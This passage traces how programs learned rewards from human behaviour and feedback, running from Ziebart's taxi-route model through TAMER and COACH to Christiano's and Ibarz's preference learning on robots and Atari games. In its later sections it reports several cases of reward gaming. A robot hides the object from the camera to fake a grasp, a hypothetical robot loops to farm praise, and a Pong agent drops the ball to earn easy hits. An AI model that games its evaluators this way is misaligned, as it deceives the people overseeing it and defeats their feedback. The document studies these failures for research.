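To test the method on real behaviour, the researchers recruited 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. GPS devices recorded their driving for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the recordings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and divided the data into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of these trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.

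The researchers described each route with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road, the miles at each speed and the number of hard left turns. They used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. To save time, they limited the program to a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination.

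| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Predictions sharing at least 90% | Average log probability of real routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | |
| Noise at each action, most probable path | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Noise at each action, cheapest path | 77.7% | 50.8% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

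Ziebart and colleagues report that their model's advantage was statistically significant on every measure, but it was only about 1 to 2 percentage points better than its closest rival at predicting a single route. Most of the gain over predicting the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences, which both models did. The difference in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave the real route nearly three times as much probability on a typical trip.

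In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment. The shared distance rose to 82.6 per cent and the share of close matches to 61.0 per cent. But they also trained on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new features helped. In a separate test that isolated the effect of time and traffic, adding them raised the share of correctly predicted turns from 91.0 to 93.2 per cent. The best model based on past turns at the same junction predicted 86.2 per cent correctly.

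The model could also predict where a driver was going. A taxi heading west is probably not on its way to the eastern suburbs, since starting west would be an inefficient way to get there. After a tenth of the trip, the model's prediction was 6.7 kilometres from the real destination on average, compared with 7.7 for Predestination, an earlier system. By 80 per cent of the trip, the two were almost equally accurate.

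All these tests measure prediction, so a model can score well by predicting a bad habit. The researchers also wanted to recommend routes but found the quality of recommendations hard to assess. The pooled weights hide disagreement between drivers, much as average part-worths can hide differences between hotel guests.

### From path probabilities to paired comparisons

If one divides the probability of path A by that of path B, Z cancels:

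P(A) / P(B) = e^(R(A) − R(B))

If A and B are the only options, their probabilities must sum to 1, so

P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards of whole paths as the scores. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) also treats a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, which can be split into comparisons between the chosen path and each of the others.

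The derivation requires both paths to belong to the same choice, because trips with different starts or destinations have different values of Z, which don't cancel. It also requires the outcome of each action to be certain. The corridor robot's direct trajectory has an undiscounted return of 8 and the detour has 6, so the formula gives a probability of 0.88 for preferring the direct one. But the robot's wheels can slip, and the detour needs four successful moves instead of two. The 2008 paper's approximation for random outcomes multiplies each e^R by the probability that the moves succeed, which raises the figure to 0.90. An owner comparing two recordings has no reason to favor a trajectory because its moves were more likely to succeed.

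The remaining condition is that people make the same kind of error when judging paths as when choosing them, which algebra can't establish. A taxi driver picks a route while driving and never sees most of the alternatives, whereas someone comparing two recordings sees both in full. Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals suggest that the same reward function may not explain both a person's driving and their judgments.

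### What the exponential form assumes about mistakes

In an abstract from 2007, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey claimed that the method was more robust to noise than maximum margin planning and removed the ambiguity about rewards. They also claimed that the learner would do nearly as well as the expert on the expert's true reward, even if the data could not reveal that reward. This last claim follows from matching the features, with the same proviso about missing features as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. The claim about ambiguity is true only in the narrower sense that maximum entropy selects one distribution over paths. It can't show that the weights are what the driver values. If a city's motorways are its only three-lane roads, the routes can't show whether a driver prefers motorways or wide roads.

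The exponential form also implies that a path whose reward is lower by 1 is always about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen, whether the trip takes five minutes or an hour and whether the difference is obvious or hidden. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for single actions from axioms, chiefly the independence condition in Luce's choice axiom. Although the derivation shows that the rule is coherent, people may not choose this way.

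The small probabilities of bad routes can add up when there are many of them. If one route is best and 1,000 detours each have a reward that is lower by 5, each detour is very unlikely, but together they have a probability of 87 per cent. Limiting the taxi model to reasonably good routes reduced this problem.

Uncertain outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose a road with a level crossing costs 0 if the barrier is up and 4 if it is down, with equal chances, and another road always costs 2. The average costs are equal, but the 2008 approximation averages e^−cost instead, so it predicts that 79 per cent of drivers will take the crossing, as though they had some control over the barrier. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) introduced a version for information that arrives step by step, such as the position of the barrier.

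Like the helicopter program, these versions cannot detect a consistent mistake. If a driver avoids a bridge because he wrongly believes it is always congested, a navigation system that uses the preferences inferred from his routes will send other drivers the long way round.

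## Reinforcement learning from praise and rankings before deep networks

Few people could fly a helicopter well enough to show a program what they want, but most could tell a good flight from a bad one. From about 2000, researchers tried to train programs using only such judgments. In some experiments, people praised or scolded a program while it acted. In others, people or programs standing in for them compared two pieces of behaviour.

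### Cobot in LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO was a text-based online world whose users met in virtual rooms, talked, and typed verbs such as "comfort" to act out feelings. Cobot was a program in its Living Room that answered questions about who talked to whom. In May 2000, Cobot's designers also let it act without being prompted, and used reinforcement learning to learn what users liked. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report the first five months in *Cobot*.

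Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could keep quiet, raise a topic such as sports or politics, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. It could also start a "roll call", a local game in which someone announces an opinion and everyone who shares it joins in. Users could respond by typing "reward" or "punish". A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spanking as a weaker punishment.

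Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of everyone in the room. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) write in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that they did this partly to stop the most active trainers from dominating. One person, "User M", supplied 594 of the 3,171 rewards and punishments, while 218 of the 254 users who gave any feedback did so 20 times or fewer. Cobot took 63,123 actions, so it received feedback about once every 20 actions.

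For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random. User M's policy chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. The policy for User S, another keen trainer, chose to comment on the mood of the room 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a random policy. A few preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls when there had already been several.

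The average reward fell during the experiment, which would normally mean that the learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues suggested instead that users grew bored with things they had enjoyed at first, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned to do what they had rewarded. The researchers therefore judged Cobot by whether each policy matched the user's own pattern of rewards, and for M and S it matched well. The match confirms that the algorithm worked, but Cobot had learned the policies from those same rewards, so the match can't show whether User M still enjoyed the roll calls in October.

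### How people give rewards

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people give rewards in the way learning algorithms are designed for. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. All but one succeeded, but they didn't use rewards in the way the algorithm was designed for.

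Many people tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, presumably to get her to pick it up. The algorithm applied the reward to whatever had just happened, so it could strengthen an irrelevant action.

Participants also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's rewards were positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. They may have wanted to encourage her or noticed that she didn't react immediately to punishment.

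Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's teachers gave more feedback per action as training went on, and several said they had realised their feedback was helping. The setting may also explain the difference, since Sophie's teachers had a short task and a payment that depended on the result, while LambdaMOO's users could lose interest over several months.

### TAMER and the meaning of praise

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas took a different view of what a reward from a person means. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's approval and always takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a loop with three steps:

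1. Predict how much approval each available action would get in the present state.
2. Take the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer presses a key for praise or criticism, compare the signal with the prediction and correct the model. If the trainer does nothing, leave the model alone, since he may have stopped paying attention.

In their experiments the prediction was a weighted sum of features, and each correction was

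new weight = old weight + step size × (signal − prediction) × feature

This has the same form as Elo's rule, with the signal as the actual score and the prediction as the expected one.

An ordinary reinforcement learning program adds up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the approval it predicts for the next action. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who praises the corridor robot for moving right means that the move was correct given where it leads.

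Treating this praise as an ordinary reward can have strange results. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step right and −0.5 for every step left, and the wheels never slip. From cell 4, one more step right earns 1 and ends the run at the charger. If the robot alternates between left and right forever, its return with γ = 0.9 is

(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 2.1

A robot that maximises its return will never reach the charger, because it can collect more praise by moving in a loop. Trainers tend to give more praise than criticism, which makes such loops more likely. TAMER instead goes right in every cell, because it expects the trainer to approve of that action.

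The drawback is that the trainer has to evaluate individual steps. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) noted that algorithms which pursue long-term reward are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design.

People also need time to react. In the mountain car problem the program acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge one action before the next. Knox and Stone assumed that each signal was a response to something that had happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

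### Tetris in three games

Tetris was a better match for human reaction times because each action was the placement of a whole piece. Nine people trained TAMER to play, and Knox and Stone counted the third attempt, after two for practice. They compared the results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
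|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

People taught the program to play Tetris tolerably within minutes, but the best automatic methods eventually became thousands of times better. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve its play further. Tetris has an obvious score that a program can maximise without human help. Trainers are more useful in tasks that lack such a score, or where thousands of practice runs would be dangerous or expensive.

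TAMER had a smaller advantage in the mountain car task, where 19 people trained it. It was ahead of a conventional program for the first five runs, but after that the conventional program, whose settings were chosen for a session of 20 runs, did about as well. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

### COACH and feedback that depends on the learner

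Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Participants recruited online had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight across the green squares ("bad"), took a safe but roundabout path ("alright") or took the best path ("good"). In the third round, it took the roundabout path for every participant. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

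| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average response to the first step of the third |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen a bad dog and criticism from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a signal is a comment on the learner's current policy. They modelled it as the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

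Q is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V is the average return from following the current policy throughout. Suppose the bad, roundabout and best paths have returns of 0, 6 and 10. For a dog that nearly always takes the bad path, the roundabout path has an advantage of about 6 − 0 = 6. Once the dog nearly always takes the best path, the roundabout path has an advantage of about 6 − 10 = −4.

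Their algorithm, COACH, doesn't predict the signal at all. It uses the signal to change the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters = α × f × (gradient of ln π(a | s))

Here f is the feedback, α is the step size, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the learner always behaves well, its actions have no advantage over its policy, and the trainer can stop giving feedback, as Cobot's satisfied users did.

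TAMER and COACH respond differently when the trainer's praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it moved forward after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward signal for staying, so the smaller reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

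COACH taught the same robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER taught it the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined skills from separate lessons. One of the researchers did the training and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for, so the result doesn't show how the two methods would compare with ordinary users. The dog experiment also doesn't fit the advantage formula closely. A dog that takes the roundabout path for a third time has neither improved nor got worse, so the formula predicts feedback of about zero. Participants gave −18.3, perhaps because they were tired of waiting for an improvement.

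*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from the raw images of the game Minecraft.

### Two beginnings in 2011

A trainer who praises or scolds needs a standard for what counts as good, and it can shift over time. Picking the better of two attempts doesn't require such a standard. In 2011 two groups, working independently, presented methods for reinforcement learning from comparisons at the same European conference.

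Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park ranked actions. Their program repeated these steps:

1. Choose a sample of states.
2. In each state, simulate every available action, followed by the current policy.
3. Rank the actions by how well the simulations turned out.
4. Train a model to predict the ranking from a description of the state.
5. Adopt the policy of taking the top-ranked action, and start again.

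Earlier programs had learned only which action was best in each state. A ranking also records that the second action is better than the third, so the program can learn something even when the simulations don't clearly show which action is best. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that no person took part. The program got its rankings from a reward function it already had.

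Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had an expert rank whole demonstrations by a robot. Their program fitted a score to the rankings, searched for a policy with a high score, and had the robot demonstrate that policy for the expert to rank next. It scored a policy by how much time the robot spent in different situations rather than by its controller's settings, because a tiny change to those settings can produce completely different behaviour. Wilson and colleagues objected that the demonstrations had to be long enough to show how the robot typically divided its time, and that the expert had to know how well a demonstrated policy would perform.

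### A price for death

Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues extended the ranking of actions in 2012 and applied it to tasks including a simulated cancer treatment. Each month the program chose a dose of chemotherapy. A higher dose shrank the tumour but was more toxic, and the patient could die. Earlier researchers had assigned numerical rewards to the outcomes, including −60 for a death.

Fürnkranz and colleagues thought this number arbitrary, yet it can determine which treatment the program chooses. Suppose a higher dose raises the risk of death by one percentage point but otherwise adds an average of one point of reward. If the penalty for death is 60 points, the added risk lowers the average reward by 0.6 points, so the program should give the higher dose. If the penalty is 600, the added risk lowers it by 6 points, so the program should give the lower dose.

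They compared outcomes instead. Survival was better than death. Between two surviving patients, the one with a smaller tumour and less toxicity had the better outcome. If one had the smaller tumour and the other had less toxicity, the program treated the outcomes as incomparable.

These rules are easier to defend than the number 60, but they don't remove the trade-off between a better recovery and a higher risk of death. Suppose 95 per cent of patients given treatment A recover better than anyone given treatment B, but the other 5 per cent die, while nobody given B dies. If we compare a random patient from each group, the patient given A does better 95 per cent of the time. A program that follows the majority of comparisons will choose A, and would do so even if 40 per cent died. Comparing the treatments as a whole could take the death rate into account, and a standard gamble could measure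 how much risk a patient would accept, but both require someone to judge the risk.

### Wilson's short trajectories

Wilson and colleagues wanted questions that a person could answer quickly. Their program showed an expert two short trajectories that started from the same state, and the expert chose the one closer to the behaviour they had in mind. Most trajectories were 10 steps long. Those for a simulated bicycle were 300 steps long, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

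The model assumes that the expert has a target policy. For each trajectory, let d be its average distance from what the target policy would do from the same starting point, adding up the differences in states and actions at each step. The expert then prefers the first trajectory with probability

P(first) = Φ( (d₂ − d₁) / σ )

This applies Thurstone's normal curve to distances instead of the seriousness of crimes. The expert usually answers correctly when one trajectory is much closer, and guesses when both are equally close.

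The program starts with a prior over policies and updates it after each answer. Suppose there are only two candidates for the target, equally likely at first, and σ is 1:

| If the target is | d₁ | d₂ | Probability of choosing the first trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0 | 2.5 | Φ(1.5) = 0.93 |
| Policy B | 2.0 | 1.5 | Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 |

The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.31) = 0.75 if the expert chooses the first trajectory, and falls to 0.09 if the expert chooses the second. Real policies have continuous parameters, so the program represented the posterior with a large random sample of policies and selected the most probable one at the end.

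Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions. The first draws two policies from the posterior and runs both from a random starting state. If their trajectories differ enough, the program shows them to the expert. The second generates a set of candidate questions and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most. A question is useless by this measure if every plausible policy predicts the same answer with the same probability. The value of information used in the prenatal testing program instead measured how much an answer would improve the decision.

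The program learned effective policies from the comparisons on four standard control problems, and choosing the questions could be substantially more efficient than asking random ones. The random questions were a weak baseline, though, because they compared policies drawn from the prior and ignored all previous answers.

The experiments also used an automated expert, which measured distances from a good policy in the way the learner assumed and made random errors. A person might care about something these distances miss, such as a brief wobble on the bicycle, and might answer inconsistently. The model also assumes that behaviour closer to the expert's target is better, so the expert would prefer the way of riding they had in mind even if the program found a better one.

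### Duelling bandits and preferences that run in a circle

The same problem has a simpler form without states or trajectories. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a numerical reward. It has to balance trying options against using the best one so far. In 2009 Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims studied a version they called duelling bandits, in which the program picks two options and learns only which one wins.

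Their main application was web search. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results attract more clicks. A click is evidence about which method is better, though on its own it doesn't measure how good either one is.

The program should lose as little as possible while it learns. If the best method would beat one of the two methods the engine is testing 60 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, the loss for that duel is (0.6 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.3. The loss is zero once the engine uses the best method for both sides of the duel.

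This requires a best option. Yue and Joachims assumed that each option has a hidden utility, and that the difference in utility determines the probability of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The option with the highest utility then beats every other more than half the time. But majorities can run in a circle even if no individual is inconsistent. Suppose that A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. Later researchers proposed several definitions of the best option, which give different answers here:

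| Definition of best | Result |
|---|---|
| Beats every other option | None |
| Beats the most other options | All three tie |
| Highest average chance of winning | B, with 65%, ahead of A with 50% and C with 35% |
| A random mixture that no option beats more than half the time | A two thirds of the time, B and C one sixth each |

The average favours B because B beats C so heavily. It also depends on which options are listed, since adding several near-copies of C would raise B's average further. The mixture, which comes from game theory, avoids this problem, and researchers have since used the idea to train language models. But it is a strange rule for a robot or a doctor, who would have to choose at random between options that people judge quite differently.

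### Learning a policy, a preference relation or a utility

By the mid-2010s there were many such methods, but little agreement about what they had in common. Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote in an early survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that it was still unclear what exactly preference learning is and how it relates to other kinds of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) was fuller and divided the methods by what they learn from the comparisons.

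Some methods learn a policy directly. Wilson's program, for example, maintains a posterior over policies and never estimates a reward. Skipping the reward estimate avoids a step that could introduce errors, but the learned policy, like one copied from an expert, may be useless after a small change in the environment.

Other methods learn a preference relation, a model that predicts which of two actions or trajectories is better. Cheng and colleagues' ranking of actions is an example. A general model of this kind can represent circular preferences, but the program then needs one of the definitions above to decide what to do.

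The third group learns a utility, as Akrour and his colleagues did. A utility can't represent circular preferences, but it can score behaviour that nobody has compared, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a policy with a high score. Because the program learns the preferences separately from the behaviour, it can practise many times between questions. Later researchers chose this approach when they replaced hand-made scores with neural networks.

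The early methods stayed small partly because many needed a simulator or another accurate model of the environment. Cheng's program simulated every action in every sampled state, and Wilson's simulated trajectories both to form questions and to update the posterior. Researchers working with real robots often lacked such a model and found it hard to learn one.

Learning was also limited by the small number of answers available. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so ten perfectly reliable answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and errors reduce that number. Researchers therefore kept the policies and utilities simple, often using weighted sums of hand-designed features, so that a program had few parameters to learn and needed fewer comparisons. However, a trainer could not teach a preference about anything the features left out.

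## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2019

By 2015, researchers at DeepMind had trained deep neural networks to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, using the game's score as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to use such networks for tasks that have no score, such as scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write a suitable reward function. TAMER's trainers could reward every action, but a person could not do this for the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that deep reinforcement learning takes.

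Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had people judge a tiny sample of an agent's behaviour. A neural network learned to predict these judgments and supplied the rewards for the rest.

### Three processes side by side

The system consists of three processes, none of which waits for the others:

1. A policy network plays the game or moves a simulated robot. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from a second network, the reward predictor.
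2. The program cuts pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward predictor trains on the person's answers, and the first process uses the updated version.

As the policy improves, the clips show new behaviour, so people can correct the predictor's mistakes about it.

Clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. They could choose one clip, call a tie, or click "can't tell". The program discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". Wilson's program had started both trajectories from the same state, but these clips usually began in different states. The researchers told people to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the player had got into that position.

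The predictor gives each step of a clip a reward, and the clip's score is the sum of those rewards. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the person prefers the first clip.

Training minimises the logistic loss, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the reverse if they chose clip 2. For a tie, both are 0.5.

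If the sums are 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if they choose clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2.

People also make careless mistakes, so the researchers assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. Half of the random answers favour each clip, which changes the probability to

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71

The allowance makes little difference here, but it matters when one clip is obviously better. With sums of 10 and 0, the original formula gives the worse clip about a one in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single mistaken choice adds 10.0 to the loss. With the allowance it adds only 3.0, and training is less likely to distort the predicted rewards to fit the mistake.

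People compare whole clips, so a single comparison doesn't show which moment made one clip better. The reward predictor has to infer this from many comparisons in which the same events recur in different combinations. Conjoint analysis similarly infers how much people value a hotel's breakfast from their judgments of whole hotels.

Comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. In the corridor, such a constant could make the robot avoid the charger forever. The researchers normalised the predicted rewards to average zero. They also hid the ends of games and robot runs from the program, because ending a run when the robot falls over reveals that falling matters. Hiding the endings also made the constant harmless, since no policy could gain or lose by ending a run early.

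### Choosing questions by disagreement

The program trained three reward predictors, each on a different random resample of the person's answers, then normalised their outputs and averaged them to get the reward. It also used the predictors to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each predictor to estimate which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the estimates varied most.

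For example, suppose the three predictors give the first clip in one pair a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, and all give the first clip in another pair a 50 per cent chance. The average is 50 per cent for both pairs, but the program would select the first pair for a person to judge. The predictions for the second pair all indicate a close choice, so a person's answer would probably improve the predictors less.

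Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and would ideally have calculated the value of information, as the prenatal testing program did.

### Robots, games and a backflip

The researchers first used tasks with a known reward. They compared training on that reward with training on answers about which of two clips was better, with the reward hidden from the learning program. The answers came either from people or from a second program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

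On eight simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 comparisons per task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons it did slightly better, perhaps because the predictor also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward. People's answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked considerably better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to help.

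The seven Atari games were harder. Here people made 5,500 comparisons per game:

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest | Synthetic answers eventually came close, but learning was slower |
| Q*bert | The same with synthetic answers; with people's answers, the program never beat the first level |
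| Space Invaders, Breakout | Substantial progress with synthetic answers, but never equal |
| Enduro | Better with people's answers |

In the racing game Enduro, a player has to overtake other cars, which an untrained program driving at random rarely manages. The people comparing clips tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the program had something to learn from before it had passed a car. In most other games, training on people's answers worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse. Each result with people comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. One of the authors also supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks.

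The method was cheap. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours and would have cost 36 dollars at the American minimum wage, while computing cost about 25 dollars. Each comparison involved two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered about half of one per cent of the 50 million training steps.

Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who followed written instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break rough ties. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can pass on a known goal through comparisons, but they show little about whether the method can learn what people want when nobody has told them what to look for.

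The researchers then tried to teach behaviours for which they had no reward function. The Hopper robot learned to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the program learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this.

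The only measure of success for the three new behaviours was whether the videos looked right. DeepMind (2017) announced that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, including for new behaviours such as backflips. The paper doesn't support the claim for backflips, because the researchers gave the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves.

### What happened when they removed a part

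Christiano and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time, using synthetic answers. Collecting all the comparisons at the start was among the most damaging changes. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but had not learned to score them, so the two sides hit the ball back and forth endlessly.

The first clips come from an untrained policy, so the predictor is initially trained only on unskilled play. As the policy improves, it reaches situations where the predictor has no good data. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to do whatever the predictor overrates, and without new comparisons nothing corrects the error.

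Choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it was worse than choosing at random, possibly because the predictors disagree most about strange clips that have little to do with what the policy needs to learn next. Choosing questions carefully had been central to the prenatal testing program, where each answer took a patient's time. Here an answer took a few seconds, and random questions were often good enough.

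The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people were more consistent when making them. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so much in size. In Atari, where the program used only the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better.

Clips were much more useful than single frames. People needed a moment to understand what they were seeing, so very short clips took almost as long to judge as slightly longer ones. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length.

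Collecting human feedback throughout training cannot correct a mistake that the judges keep making. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the object. More feedback from the same camera angle would only have reinforced this behaviour.

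### What the authors claimed as new

Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented the approach. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as the later work of Akrour and his colleagues, and that they asked questions much as Wilson and his colleagues had. Their stated contribution was scale:

| | Earlier work | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Akrour: up to four degrees of freedom, or small discrete problems | Robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games |
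| Model of preferences | Akrour: a weighted sum of hand-designed features | A neural network |
| What people compared | Akrour: whole trajectories | Clips of one to two seconds |
| Source of answers | Wilson: simulated from the learner's own model | Mostly contractors, as well as synthetic answers |

Shorter clips greatly reduced the human time needed for each comparison. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time. The team also thought that methods that learn only while a trainer is giving feedback, such as COACH, would take too much human time for even their simplest tasks.

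### Adding demonstrations

The method failed on some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore a maze of rooms and do many things correctly before scoring a point. An untrained policy never gets that far, so all its clips look equally bad, and comparing them gives the predictor almost no information.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) began training with demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine sessions of each of nine games. The policy first learned to imitate these sessions, then improved through comparisons between clips of play. In some experiments, the program generated extra comparisons by pairing clips of its early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

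Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

The table compares the expert's average score with the scores of two programs that started from the demonstrations. One then learned from 6,800 comparisons and the extra ones generated from the demonstrations, and the other learned from the game's score.

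| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

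The learned reward was worse than the true one in seven games, including Seaquest, where it was worse by a factor of about 25. One reason is that a comparison records only which clip is better. If one clip earns 10 points, the answer is the same whether the other earns 11 or 100. To learn the difference, the predictor needs to be trained on clips with rewards in between. In Seaquest, the comparisons failed to capture how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

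Most of these experiments, including those in the table, used synthetic answers. When contractors answered instead, performance was similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because contractors made mistakes. They chose the wrong clip 5 to 10 per cent of the time, whereas assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random implies an error rate of about 5 per cent.

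Contractors also had their own ideas about good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised the character's death, which costs no points, and the program became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program could sometimes benefit from letting the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. They tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the program moved in promising directions, but this trapped it in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

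Some of these failures are not faults in the method. A contractor who dislikes seeing the character die has expressed a real preference, and the predictor should learn it. But that preference conflicts with the game's score, which the researchers used to measure success.

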